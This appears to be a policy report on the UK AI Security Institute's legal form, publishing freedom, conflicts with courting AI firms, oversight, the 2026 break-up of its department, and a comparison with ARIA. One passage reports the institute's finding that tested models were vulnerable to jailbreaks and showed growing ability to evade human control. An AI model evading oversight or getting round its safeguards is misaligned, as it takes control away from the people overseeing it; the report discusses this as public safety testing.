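AISI has no legal duty to publish. Like other civil servants, its researchers need their department's permission to publish official work, and a minister could refuse it. In a February 2024 account of its methods, the institute promised to publish only a selection of its results, leaving out material that was commercially confidential or sensitive for national security. Government social researchers must normally publish within 12 weeks of a final draft, but this rule covers little of AISI's work, most of which is computer science.

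AISI has a good record of publishing findings that companies might dislike. In December 2025, after testing more than 30 models, it reported that all were still vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) summarises the findings, which also included a growing ability to evade human control. Ministers promoted the report in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, alongside a statement from Jade Leung.

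The government has been less willing to say which companies refused to cooperate. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that in 2024 the Commons science committee called on the next government to name any developer that had denied AISI access before release. No official list seems to have followed. Naming a company might have pushed it to cooperate, but might also have ended negotiations.

There is much less evidence about findings that ministers might dislike. AISI's reports of rapidly growing danger mostly help ministers, because they justify spending money on AISI. The best example of an unwelcome finding is AISI's August 2026 report on its own testing incident, which embarrassed both the institute and its minister. The directors' letter of November 2026 also contained uncomfortable warnings, but the prime minister had asked for it to be published.

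AISI does not appear to have published anything that directly criticised a government policy, such as a finding that an AI system the government wanted for public services was too easy to manipulate, or that voluntary access to models was inadequate. Nor is there public evidence that ministers have blocked a paper. This proves little, since a blocked paper leaves few traces and a serving official who leaked one could be dismissed. Geoffrey Irving's largely positive account of his time at the institute is better evidence, because he was about to leave and had less reason to be tactful.

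### Speaking against government policy

An official who thinks a policy is wrong can tell ministers so. The Civil Service Code supports this by requiring civil servants to base their advice on evidence and forbidding them to ignore inconvenient facts. If someone ordered an AISI researcher to change a test result, the researcher could complain within the department and then to the Civil Service Commission. However, the Code gives officials no right to repeat their advice in public.

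Britain has rules that protect scientists who publicly disagree with ministers, but they don't apply to AISI's staff. In October 2009 the home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed David Nutt as chair of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs after Nutt had publicly criticised drug policy. The government then adopted the Principles of Scientific Advice to Government, which allow independent advisers to publish their research and discuss their advice openly, even when it conflicts with policy. The principles expressly exclude civil servants, including the AISI staff who run the tests, because other codes govern their conduct. An outside scientist on an AISI advisory panel might be able to rely on the principles. Nutt's council was a statutory body, so his case also shows that statutory status doesn't necessarily protect advisers from dismissal.

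Officials who appear before select committees similarly speak on behalf of their ministers, under government guidance known as the Osmotherly Rules. For a hearing on 13 October 2026, the witness list in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) puts Irving on the first panel, as chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution, and de Zoete on the last, with the permanent secretary of the Cabinet Office. Irving was free to tell MPs that the government's approach was wrong, but de Zoete, as an official, was there to explain it.

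This restriction is normal for civil servants, and ministers would probably share less with officials who might publicly criticise them afterwards. It is a bigger problem when the officials are among the few people who have tested a model without its safeguards, because outside experts who challenge the government's policy often cannot check the evidence behind it.

The MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee want stronger safeguards, but their report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concludes that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by research. The report also warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. If ministers then sided with the company, AISI's scientists could record their objection internally but would need permission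 to make it public.

### Testing companies while courting them

DSIT was promoting Anthropic's products while AISI, part of the same department, was looking for dangers in them. On the day Kyle renamed the institute, he also announced an agreement with Anthropic, which DSIT's new Sovereign AI unit had arranged to help both sides pursue AI's opportunities. In a statement quoted by Computer Weekly, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he looked forward to exploring how Claude, the company's AI assistant, could improve public services, and that Anthropic would keep working with AISI on evaluations.

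Khlaaf argued that safety evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships". AISI could not fully meet that standard under any legal form, because it depends on companies for access to their models. But DSIT moved further from the standard by seeking partnerships for economic growth, as in its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025).

One official also oversaw work on both aims. From August 2025, Ollie Ilott, AISI's founding director, was DSIT's interim director general for AI. The UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence* lists him as responsible for both AI opportunities and the institute. He knew AISI's work better than almost anyone, which probably helped it. But if promoting a company conflicted with publishing a result that damaged it, the decision could fall to him.

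In spring 2026 DSIT tried to win investment from Anthropic, whose dispute with the US Defense Department British officials saw as an opportunity. Reuters' *Britain woos Anthropic expansion after US defence clash, FT says* (2026) describes proposals ranging from a larger office to listing the company's shares in Britain as well as elsewhere. According to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*, DSIT staff drew up the proposals for a late May visit by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Downing Street supported them.

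Four months after those reports, AISI published its findings on Mythos 5, even though officials hoping for Anthropic's investment had reason to delay or soften them. This is strong evidence that the conflict of interest had not silenced AISI. However, DSIT no longer existed by then, and nobody outside government knows what earlier drafts contained.

De Zoete's career raises a similar concern. Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, reported that he joined DSIT in March 2026 as a part-time adviser on AI and investment. His job was to help attract "high-value investment", and he described himself as an investor in more than a hundred start-ups. By August he was running the institute. Knowing investors and founders may well help him deal with AI companies, and there is no evidence that he has favoured any of them. To judge the risk, the public would need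 a declaration of his interests as detailed as Hogarth's.

Ministers tend to reject the idea that the two aims conflict. One minister, giving evidence to UK Parliament after a trip to India, said that people too often treat adoption and safety as a trade-off, and that he was more interested in where they overlap. He has a point, since a hospital is more likely to buy an AI system that it trusts. But a company's interests and the public's can still differ over a single damaging report.

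The move to the Cabinet Office has brought the institute closer to the government's efforts to promote AI. Ministers announced in *AI to power change at the heart of government* that the institute would join the same central office as a new AI Taskforce, which is responsible for using AI to increase growth and transform public services. Kanishka Narayan leads the taskforce and also speaks for the institute. Leung, the institute's vice-chair, is also the taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office.

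Ministers could reduce the conflict without making AISI an arm's-length body. They could have the institute report to an official with no responsibility for investment, or publish a rule that staff who negotiate with companies may not ask for changes to test results. Either arrangement would depend on ministers keeping to it, but a public rule would make interference easier to identify.

### What outsiders can find out

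Much of the outside scrutiny of AISI goes through its department. Ministers answer MPs' questions about it, and select committees can call its director. But committees can struggle to get a meeting. In September 2026, Byrne complained to de Zoete that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request and had then offered a date when MPs would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). DSIT had broken up in the meantime and the institute had changed directors, so the delay was more likely due to disorganisation than reluctance. De Zoete gave evidence five weeks later.

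Besides auditing the department's accounts, the National Audit Office (NAO) can investigate whether the institute uses its money well. Ministers cannot tell the NAO what to conclude, because its head is an officer of the House of Commons. But the National Audit Act 1983 does not let the NAO question the merits of a policy. It could examine whether the institute runs its tests efficiently, for example, but not whether Kyle was right to drop bias from the institute's work.

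The Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone ask for records that a department holds. It covers AISI as part of its department, but ARIA is exempt. In September 2024 someone asked how the institute had chosen the guests for an invitation-only conference in San Francisco, and how much public money it would spend. DSIT's *Response* (2024) disclosed part of the information a week later.

Test results would be harder to get, because several exemptions could cover them:

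| Section of the Act | What it protects | Possible use at AISI |
|---|---|---|
| 22A | Unfinished research intended for publication | Results from a continuing study |
| 23 | Information from or about the security agencies | Work with GCHQ |
| 24 | National security | Methods for testing weapons knowledge |
| 35 | The making of government policy | Advice on AI legislation |
| 36 | The effective conduct of public affairs | Frank internal discussion |
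| 41 | Information given in confidence | Details of an unreleased model |
| 43 | Commercial interests | A company's unpublished plans |

The department must also weigh the public interest in disclosure before relying on most of these exemptions. It does not have to do so for those covering security agencies and confidential information, although courts consider the public interest when they decide whether a duty of confidence exists. Section 35 is available to government departments but not to most arm's-length bodies, so AISI's place in a department gives officials an extra ground for refusing requests.

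Someone whose request for information is refused can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the independent regulator. The ICO does not appear to have published a decision about AISI, but it has ruled on similar requests. The closest decision is *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), about an evaluation of AI tools for processing asylum applications. The ICO let the Home Office withhold the information because it concerned policymaking and included material given in confidence. A department could make much the same argument about AISI's tests of a company's model.

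Records of how ministers court companies may be just as hard to obtain. In ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025), the regulator let the department withhold some records of ministers' meetings with Amazon about an £8 billion investment. A complaint can still get some information released. In another case involving DSIT, the ICO (2025) accepted that national security justified redacting parts of a report, but the department had released the rest only after the regulator began investigating.

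## Permanence: what the break-up of DSIT showed

Within a day of taking office in July 2026, Andy Burnham confirmed that he would abolish DSIT, the department that housed AISI. He kept the institute and moved it closer to his office. He could have closed it almost as easily, because no law protects a directorate from the prime minister's decisions about how to organise the government.

### How a prime minister moves or closes a directorate

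The prime minister decides which departments exist and what each one does. The National Archives' *Machinery of Government and organisational change* defines a machinery-of-government change as a transfer of functions between ministers, or between a minister and a non-departmental public body. The prime minister usually informs Parliament of the change in a written statement, which neither House votes on.

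For a small function, the statement can be nearly the whole procedure. Starmer (2025), in *Machinery of Government*, moved responsibility for public-sector cyber-security from the Cabinet Office to DSIT with immediate effect. In April 2026 Starmer (2026) told MPs that a national security fund had already moved from the Foreign Office to the Cabinet Office, along with its money. Moving a larger operation involves more steps:

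| Step | Who acts | Parliament's part |
|---|---|---|
| Announce the change | Prime minister | Receives a statement but does not vote |
| Move the civil servants | The departments | None |
| Make a new accounting officer responsible | Treasury | None |
| Transfer statutory functions, contracts and property | The King, on ministers' advice | Either House can annul the order |
| Move money already voted for the year | Treasury and the departments | Must approve revised Estimates |

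Civil servants work for the Crown, so they keep their jobs when they change departments, though their pay scales may differ from those of their new colleagues. The accounting officer is normally the permanent secretary of whichever department takes on the work. Parliament had voted AISI's money for 2026–27 to DSIT, so the government will need revised Estimates, normally early in the new year, to move that money to the Cabinet Office's budget.

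Ministers use transfer orders under the *Ministers of the Crown Act 1975* to move statutory functions and to replace one minister with another in existing contracts and court cases. UK Parliament's *Ministers of the Crown Act 1975*, a list of orders under the Act, shows that recent ones went through the "made negative" procedure, in which ministers make the order first and it stays in force unless either House votes to annul it. An order that formally dissolves a department needs both Houses' approval in advance, but governments can usually avoid needing such an order by moving all the department's work elsewhere.

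These orders can come long after the change itself. Rishi Sunak created DSIT in February 2023, but the order that formalised it, *The Secretaries of State for Energy Security and Net Zero...* (2023), came into force only on 3 May. Labour moved several digital teams into DSIT in July 2024, but the related order did not reach Parliament until May 2025.

Closing AISI would take fewer steps than moving it. Ministers would not need a vote in Parliament, because no Act gives AISI functions that they would have to transfer or repeal. They could announce the closure, redeploy its staff or make them redundant, give notice on its grants and spend the rest of its budget on other research. They would still have to honour or settle its contracts and preserve its records.

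### July 2026

On 8 July, MPs questioned Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Emran Mian, DSIT's permanent secretary, about their department (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2026). Ten days later, rumours of a merger with the business department prompted two technology industry groups to publish an open letter opposing it (The Stack, 2026).

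Burnham took office on Monday 20 July, after Keir Starmer's resignation and a Labour leadership election. The next day Baroness Smith, the leader of the House of Lords, published a written statement on his behalf. Markson (2026), in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*, quotes her as saying that the changes would take practical effect that day "where possible". The fact sheet followed on Wednesday. Kendall left the government, and her department's work went to three places:

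- The renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade took research funding, including responsibility for ARIA, and the Sovereign AI unit.
- The renamed Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport took cyber-security policy, online safety and the Government Digital Service, which builds and sets standards for online public services.
- The Cabinet Office took AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector, and AISI.

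The legal titles were not divided in the same way. The Privy Council (2026), the body through which the King formally acts on ministers' advice, recorded on 21 July that Lisa Nandy had become Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and listed Science, Innovation and Technology among her legal titles. The office that signed AISI's contracts therefore survived the break-up of DSIT and passed to the culture secretary, who is not responsible for the institute. No transfer order for the 2026 changes appears to have been published by early December. Unless one exists, the institute's older contracts probably still belong in law to Nandy's office. This should cause little trouble while ministers cooperate, but it shows that the legal paperwork can lag well behind an announcement.

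Members of Parliament had trouble finding out the details. On 22 July Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, asked the new business secretary which budgets and liabilities his department had inherited from DSIT, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Secretary of State* (2026). *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (Markson, 2026) reports that by early August Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, still could not get ministers to confirm a leaked list of which teams would go where. She said this concerned "the thousands of civil servants affected". AISI's staff had more certainty than most, because ministers had named their destination on the first day.

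### The Cabinet Office and the new office inside it

Ministers said in the written statement and the fact sheet that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, but two days after the fact sheet, the UK government announced that responsibility for AISI would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC). Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that Baroness Anderson, a Cabinet Office minister, also named the OPMC when peers asked an urgent question about the break-up.

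Both answers can be right, because AISI is most likely one of the Cabinet Office teams within the OPMC. The OPMC brings together 10 Downing Street, a second prime ministerial office in Manchester called No.10 North, and the Cabinet Office teams that directly serve the prime minister and cabinet. Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary and most senior civil servant, leads it, and Louise Haigh, the first secretary of state, is its political head.

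For legal and financial purposes, it is safer to treat the institute as part of the Cabinet Office, which has published the government's main announcements about it since September. The Cabinet Office's permanent secretary also appeared before MPs with AISI's director in October. The official announcements don't go as far as *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026), which calls the OPMC a new central government department. Being part of the OPMC may matter more for access, because it puts the institute in the same management structure as Downing Street.

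The AI Taskforce is also in the OPMC, but it is a separate organisation whose job is to direct the government's AI strategy and promote the use of AI. Its staff report to Romeo and to Kanishka Narayan, while its chair, Patrick Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister. Vallance was the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic and a science minister in DSIT until the reshuffle. As in 2023, ministers cited the Vaccine Taskforce as a model.

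None of the announcements puts AISI under the new taskforce. Narayan links the two bodies, and so, since the end of September, does Jade Leung, who is the institute's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser. She can warn the people promoting AI about what the testers have found. But her influence may be smaller than those two roles suggest, because she also took up a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, and the Cabinet Office said that someone else would become the prime minister's adviser on AI.

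### Promotion or fragmentation

The government presented the changes as a promotion for AI. Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?* quotes Smith as saying that the scale of advances in AI called for "a strategic, whole-of-government approach from the centre". The new AI minister would also attend cabinet, though not as a full member. The government's account is plausible for AISI, because its findings concern the intelligence agencies, the Home Office and the defence ministry as much as any science department, and the Cabinet Office exists to coordinate them.

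Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government called the break-up a mistake. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, she argued that DSIT had been able to consider AI alongside other new technologies, computing infrastructure and the government's own digital services. Narayan now works across two departments, and neither runs the Government Digital Service, which includes the government's team for building AI tools. Dunlop also doubted that moving AI to the centre would help departments adopt it, because the digital service had struggled to transform government when it was in the Cabinet Office.

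Her colleagues supported part of the reorganisation. Hannah White, who runs the Institute for Government, welcomed the OPMC as "long overdue", since the think tank had recommended something similar in 2024. Wanting a stronger centre is consistent with thinking that DSIT should have survived.

Dunlop's criticism is strongest on the use of AI in public services, which is not AISI's job. The institute can test a model without sharing a department with the people who build government websites. Its closest technical partner, the National Cyber Security Centre, did not move. Cyber-security policy did, and The Record reported that this separated it from AI security for the first time. That could matter because many of AISI's most worrying results concern hacking. But in October, the Cabinet Office announced new work on AI and cyber risks jointly with the culture department, the institute and the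 National Cyber Security Centre, so they were still cooperating despite the separation.

DSIT also had weaknesses that its defenders tended not to mention. Ball reports that Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government, listed low morale, "perpetual restructuring" and slow progress on important policies. These are reasons to doubt that AISI would have been better off had DSIT survived, though the break-up was itself another restructuring and so an odd way to address that problem.

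In the Lords, Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, said that an organisation like the enlarged business department would need 12 months to settle, which he called "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models". He asked for reassurance that AISI and the Sovereign AI unit could keep up their momentum. Anderson replied by pointing to Narayan's place at cabinet, which addressed political priority but not the practical problem Tarassenko had raised.

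### Costs and signs of disruption

The government does not appear to have published a cost for breaking up DSIT. In 2010, the Institute for Government estimated that a wholly new department costs at least £15 million, and that one large merger had cost around £175 million, including pay settlements and lost productivity. Dunlop wrote that a reorganisation can cost hundreds of millions. These figures are for whole departments, so they are a poor guide to AISI's share. The Institute for Government also found in 2010 that the Treasury expected such changes to cost nothing overall, which left departments to absorb the expense.

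The Government Digital Service's experience is a better guide to what can go wrong. It moved from the Cabinet Office to DSIT in July 2024, and MPs on the science committee later found that changing priorities and delays caused by the move had "hamstrung" the government's digital plans (Trendall (2026), in *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*). Laura Gilbert, a former head of the government's AI incubator, said that people affected by the previous reorganisation had finally switched to their new laptops in the week Burnham announced the next one (Computer Weekly, *The departmental deckchairs have been shuffled*).

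As of early December 2026, there is little public evidence of similar damage at AISI. A consultant who works closely with government told Ball that he expected to get no work done before September or October. The institute published its report on the Mythos 5 incident two weeks after the break-up and tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. In October, Narayan still put its technical staff at over a hundred, so there was no obvious exodus. The outdated references to DSIT on its website and its slow reply to Byrne's committee are small signs of disorder.

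AISI had a difficult autumn, but the move did not cause the pause in its riskiest cyber tests or the interruption of its early access to models, and its search for a new director began before Burnham took office. The move may have made all three harder to manage, because officials arranging new budgets and reporting lines had less time for anything else, though public documents rarely record lost time of this kind.

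### Surviving by ministers' choice

The institute has survived three political changes, only one of which brought a different party to power. Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024 and kept the institute. In September 2025 a reshuffle moved 12 of the 27 people who attended cabinet to new jobs, according to the Institute for Government. Peter Kyle, who had renamed AISI, went to the business department, and Kendall took over at DSIT. When the prime minister changed in July 2026, Kendall was removed and DSIT was broken up. Narayan provided some continuity, as he had been a junior minister in DSIT since the reshuffle.

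This is a good record for a unit that a minister can close at will. It suggests that politicians of both main parties found AISI useful, and that its reputation gave it some protection. DSIT had far more staff and money, and a secretary of state to defend it in cabinet, but lasted less than three and a half years.

No prime minister has yet wanted to close AISI. Sunak founded it, Starmer's government narrowed its remit but kept funding it, and Burnham wanted AI near the centre of his government. In his first week, Burnham scrapped the previous government's digital identity scheme and redirected its money towards a tax cut on electricity bills, and he could have done the same with AISI.

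An Act would have made the institute harder to close but would not have spared it the upheaval. ARIA, which has its own Act, also had to change departments that week.

Closing AISI would be awkward for the current government, which has given it a role in Britain's G20 presidency and cited its warnings in public. Those commitments are political, and a later prime minister could drop them.

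## ARIA and other bodies with a different legal form

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had the same parent department as AISI until July 2026, but its legal position was very different. ARIA funds research that will probably fail but would matter a great deal if it worked. Ministers modelled it on DARPA, the American defence research agency. The UK government's policy statement *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2021) presented the agency as a complement to UK Research and Innovation.

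ARIA employs far fewer people than AISI. It had 86 staff in March 2026, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). Its budget is several times larger than AISI's because most of the money goes to outside teams. By March 2026 it had committed over £500 million and was supporting more than 200 such teams.

### What the Act created

Section 1 of the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* establishes ARIA as a "body corporate", which gives it legal personality. Under paragraph 1 of Schedule 1, ARIA is not a servant or agent of the Crown, and its property does not belong to the Crown. Paragraph 17 lets it borrow money, buy land, accept gifts and form companies, none of which AISI can do in its own name.

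In July 2025 ARIA signed a collaboration agreement with AISI, which ARIA's annual report still calls the AI Safety Institute. ARIA could take on obligations itself, but only the Secretary of State could do so for AISI.

Under section 2 of the Act, ARIA "may" conduct, commission or support research, so it has no duty to study any particular subject. It need only have regard to the benefits for the United Kingdom, such as economic growth or a better quality of life. Section 11 defines scientific research broadly enough to include testing AI models, but the Act gives ARIA no power over outsiders, so it would have to ask developers for access, as AISI does.

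### Appointments and ministers' powers

Ministers choose the people who oversee ARIA, and those people choose the managers. Under paragraph 2 of Schedule 1, the Secretary of State appoints the chair and most of the other non-executive members. Non-executive members must form a majority of the board, and the government's chief scientific adviser has a seat automatically.

The Secretary of State appointed the first chief executive. Under paragraph 3, the chair has since appointed the executive members after consulting the non-executives. A minister can veto an appointment only on national security grounds. Kathleen Fisher, who previously ran an office at DARPA, became chief executive in February 2026 and was the first appointed this way. Paragraph 4 limits a chief executive to two terms of up to five years each.

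AISI's leaders are less independent of ministers. When Jade Leung became the institute's vice-chair in September 2026, the Cabinet Office announced her appointment jointly with the prime minister and Kanishka Narayan.

ARIA's chair is much less secure than its chief executive. Paragraph 6 lets the Secretary of State remove a non-executive member, including the chair, for long absence, for unfitness, or on "such other grounds as the Secretary of State considers appropriate". A minister who disliked ARIA's choices could therefore lawfully replace the chair, and the new chair would then appoint the next chief executive. This would take time and attract attention.

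The Secretary of State can give ARIA directions only under section 5, when this is "necessary or expedient in the interests of national security", and ARIA must comply. Ministers have no general power to order it to fund or drop a project. Section 6 requires ARIA to give the Secretary of State information needed for the minister's functions relating to ARIA, even if ARIA received it in confidence, but data protection law and legal privilege still apply.

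The strongest promises about research freedom are in DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), which sets out how the agency and the department work together. Paragraph 3.2 gives ARIA "maximum autonomy" over its choice of research, and paragraph 9.2 protects its announcements from political interference. By its own terms, the agreement creates no legal powers or responsibilities, so a court could enforce the limits in the Act more easily than its promises.

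ARIA still has to explain its actions to Parliament. On 8 September 2026, Fisher defended its partnerships with American firms before a House of Lords committee (Times Higher Education, *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships*, 2026). Fisher argued that keeping science companies in Britain was not ARIA's responsibility alone. The day before, it was a minister who explained AISI's testing incident.

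### Failure, pay and purchasing

Section 3 allows ARIA to give particular weight to the possible benefits of research that carries a high risk of failure. If an auditor asks why a project produced nothing, ARIA can answer that Parliament expected some projects to fail. Public bodies also normally need approval for spending that is "novel, contentious or repercussive", but under paragraph 16.4 of DSIT's framework, ARIA's research does not fall into that category merely because it is novel or contentious.

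The tolerance covers failed experiments but not administrative failures such as losing confidential data. Under paragraph 18.2, ARIA is expected to take a conventional approach to legal, operational and information risks.

ARIA used this freedom during 2025–26, when it altered parts of Safeguarded AI, its programme on making AI systems safe, and doubled its investment in a programme on computing hardware. AISI can also change its research plans, but it has no statutory provision to cite if critics call an abandoned project a waste.

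ARIA's staff are not civil servants, but paragraph 8 of Schedule 1 to the Act still requires the Secretary of State's consent to what it pays them. Its freedom to pay very high salaries came from the Chancellor, who in September 2022 allowed it to exceed the Treasury's approval thresholds for 24 senior roles over ten years. Four are executive posts, and the others are for programme managers, scientific staff and heads of unit.

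Recruiting is much easier with a ten-year permission on pay than with approval for one salary at a time, which is roughly what AISI has had to seek. The permission is still a Treasury decision, and ministers could have made a similar decision for a directorate.

Public bodies usually have to advertise large contracts and judge bids by published criteria, but ARIA is exempt by law. Paragraph 17 of Schedule 3 exempted it from the regulations then in force, and current procurement law excludes it along with MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. ARIA can therefore choose a specialist supplier quickly. The risk is that it could favour people its staff know, and a losing bidder would have fewer grounds for complaint.

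DSIT also let ARIA operate under a single business case for its first multi-year budget. Once the Treasury had approved it, ARIA did not need to submit another for each programme. This saved a good deal of work, but the concession was tied to the 2020 spending settlement and the Act does not protect it.

### What ARIA must disclose

ARIA is outside the Freedom of Information Act 2000 because that Act applies to listed public authorities, and Parliament did not add ARIA to the list. ARIA's own Act has no section expressly excluding it. Several paragraphs of Schedule 3 to ARIA's Act add it by name to laws that use the freedom of information definition of a public authority, because that definition does not cover it.

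ARIA is still subject to some outside scrutiny. Under the framework, it must publish information about its larger operating costs and, unless national security prevents this, the recipients of its programme funding. The Environmental Information Regulations also apply to it. Paragraphs 1 and 2 of Schedule 3 bring it under the laws on public records and the parliamentary ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies.

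People can ask ARIA's sponsoring department for information it holds about the agency, but under paragraph 8.2 of the framework, ARIA is not expected to supply extra material to help the department answer. A journalist might therefore get a departmental official's email about an ARIA programme but not ARIA's own assessment of the programme.

Supporters of ARIA's exemption from the Freedom of Information Act argued that requests would burden a small agency. This argument was never very persuasive, since DARPA is subject to the equivalent American law. ARIA has also grown since then, and its budget is due to reach £400 million a year.

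### The ten-year bar on dissolution

Section 8 allows the Secretary of State to dissolve ARIA by regulations, but not within ten years of the day the Act passed. UK Parliament records that day as 24 February 2022, so the Secretary of State cannot use this power before 24 February 2032. ARIA did not legally exist for the first 11 months of that period, so the restriction protects it for just over nine years.

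After the bar ends, a minister must consult ARIA before making the regulations, and section 10 requires both Houses to approve them. The framework also schedules a formal review for 2032. Researchers who join a long programme can therefore be fairly confident that their employer will survive a change of minister.

A government with a majority could still pass a new Act to close ARIA earlier, since no Parliament can bind a later one. A minister could also leave the agency in place with little or no money, because section 4 provides that the Secretary of State "may" make grants to ARIA and sets no minimum.

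DSIT planned to increase ARIA's funding from £184 million in 2025–26 to £220 million the next year, £300 million in each of the two years after that, and £400 million in 2029–30. It also promised to look for chances to add more. The planned total for the four years from 2026–27 is £1.22 billion, about five times AISI's. Legislation did not produce this growth, because ministers were free to give ARIA less.

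### How long each took to set up

The government announced money for ARIA in the Budget of 11 March 2020, and ministers announced the agency's name in February 2021. ARIA came into legal existence on 25 January 2023, under the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 (Commencement) Regulations 2023*. This was just over 34 months after the Budget and nearly two years after ministers announced the name. AISI took a little over six months, from the announcement of the taskforce on 24 April 2023 to the institute's launch in November.

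Setting up ARIA took 34 months, and the bill was in Parliament for only about a third of that time. Ministers spent 356 days preparing the bill before introducing it on 2 March 2021. Parliament passed it 359 days later, and the Act was fully in force 335 days after that. If both Houses had passed the bill in a day and the other stages had taken just as long, setting up ARIA would still have taken almost 23 months.

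The first stage of setting up ARIA coincided with the pandemic, when ministers and officials had more urgent work. In the last stage, plans to launch the agency in 2022 went on hold after the incoming chief executive decided not to take the job, Hebden reports in *UK government formally establishes ARIA as an independent body*. A directorate can also lose its chosen leader, but officials can run it in the meantime without establishing a board.

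AISI also had advantages that had little to do with its legal form. Rishi Sunak wanted results before the Bletchley summit, and a small team could begin useful work before it had a permanent structure. ARIA was meant to make long-term investments, so it had no comparable deadline. The directorate form probably saved AISI many months, but probably not the full 28 by which the two periods differ.

The gap is wider when measured to the start of each organisation's main work. AISI had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024. By December 2025 ARIA had committed £475 million "in under two years", so its large funding commitments probably began in early 2024. The two organisations therefore reached this stage at about the same time, although ARIA had started three years earlier.

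Ministers might have started ARIA sooner by running it inside a department first. Schedule 2 of the Act lets the Secretary of State transfer staff, property and contracts to ARIA from the government or from UK Research and Innovation. A temporary team could have chosen ARIA's first programmes while the bill was in Parliament, then transferred to the new body. Much of this preparation would not have needed another legal basis, though any new grants made before the transfer would have.

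### The two compared

| | AISI | ARIA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Ministers' decision; part of the Cabinet Office | Act of 2022; separate legal person |
| Start-up time | Just over 6 months, April to November 2023 | Just over 34 months, March 2020 to January 2023 |
| Planned budget, 2026–27 | £60 million | £220 million |
| Planned budget, 2029–30 | £60 million | £400 million |
| Pay | Civil service rules, with exceptions for specialists | Own pay policy; 24 senior roles free of Treasury pay thresholds |
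| Ministerial control | Ministers can give any lawful instruction | Directions only for national security; ministers appoint the chair |
| Openness | Freedom of Information Act applies | Freedom of Information Act does not apply |
| Closure | Ministers can decide without a vote | New Act needed before February 2032; then regulations that both Houses approve |

The planned budgets date from October 2025 and leave out AISI's share of the extra money in the November 2026 Budget. AISI's budget has to pay for its own large research staff, while ARIA mostly funds people who work elsewhere.

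### What July 2026 did to ARIA

The government has twice broken up the department sponsoring ARIA. The business department that took ARIA's bill through Parliament was broken up in February 2023, 13 days after ARIA came into existence, and DSIT took over as sponsor. When DSIT was later broken up, *Machinery of Government changes* did not mention ARIA. ARIA moved with research funding to the renamed business department, which it now names on its website as its sponsor.

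The Act remained in force and needed no amendment, because it refers to "the Secretary of State" rather than DSIT. The business secretary could take over the powers to make grants and appoint the board. ARIA's staff kept the same employer and its contracts stayed in its own name, whereas AISI's older contracts need a transfer order.

ARIA kept its legal identity when DSIT ceased to exist, but the change still affected its funding and left its published agreements out of date. Parliament had voted ARIA's grant to DSIT, so the money has to move between departments, as AISI's does. ARIA's published framework agreement is still with DSIT. DSIT was supposed to review it by January 2026, but the government's page for the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency framework agreement* shows no update after April 2023. The older *Agreement on the Independence of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency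 (ARIA)*, which the UK government made with the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments, names DSIT's predecessor.

The agency also has new overseers in the Commons. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) reports that a new committee would cover the business department and its associated bodies. The science committee, whose chair had objected to Matt Clifford's conflict of interest, would officially cover only the Government Office for Science. An Act can keep a public body in existence without guaranteeing that the same MPs will continue to scrutinise it.

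Clifford's resignation as ARIA's chair that August disrupted ARIA more than the change of department did, because it left ministers to choose his successor, who will appoint ARIA's future executives. The Act did not protect ARIA from ministers making that choice, and was not meant to.

### Whether a funder's independence suits a tester

ARIA's independence makes sense because ministers are poor judges of which high-risk research will succeed, and they rarely need the results by a particular date. By contrast, if intelligence agencies suspect that a new model can help someone make a biological weapon, a minister may reasonably want AISI to test it that week. It would be strange for a government to create an institute for this work that could refuse because it had other priorities.

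The section 5 power to give directions on national security would also reach further at AISI than at ARIA. ARIA funds work on subjects from neural implants to Arctic observation, so the power does not affect most of its portfolio. Nearly everything AISI tests has some connection to national security. If Parliament copied the section word for word, ministers could probably direct most of the institute's programme, and perhaps stop it from publishing. Ministers' power over a tester would need to be narrower than their power over a funder, or be limited by a separate rule that they may order a test but not change the result.

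Secrecy is a smaller obstacle, as AWE's nuclear work shows. ARIA's framework requires it to have a vetted national security adviser and a board member responsible for security. A separate AISI would need much stricter arrangements.

Company secrets could cause more trouble, because a provision like section 6 of ARIA's Act would let ministers request information that a developer had given the institute in confidence. The developer would be little better protected from ministers than it is now, when the institute is part of their department. It might worry more about disclosure to officials trying to attract its investment than to officials assessing its risks, but the Act does not distinguish between them.

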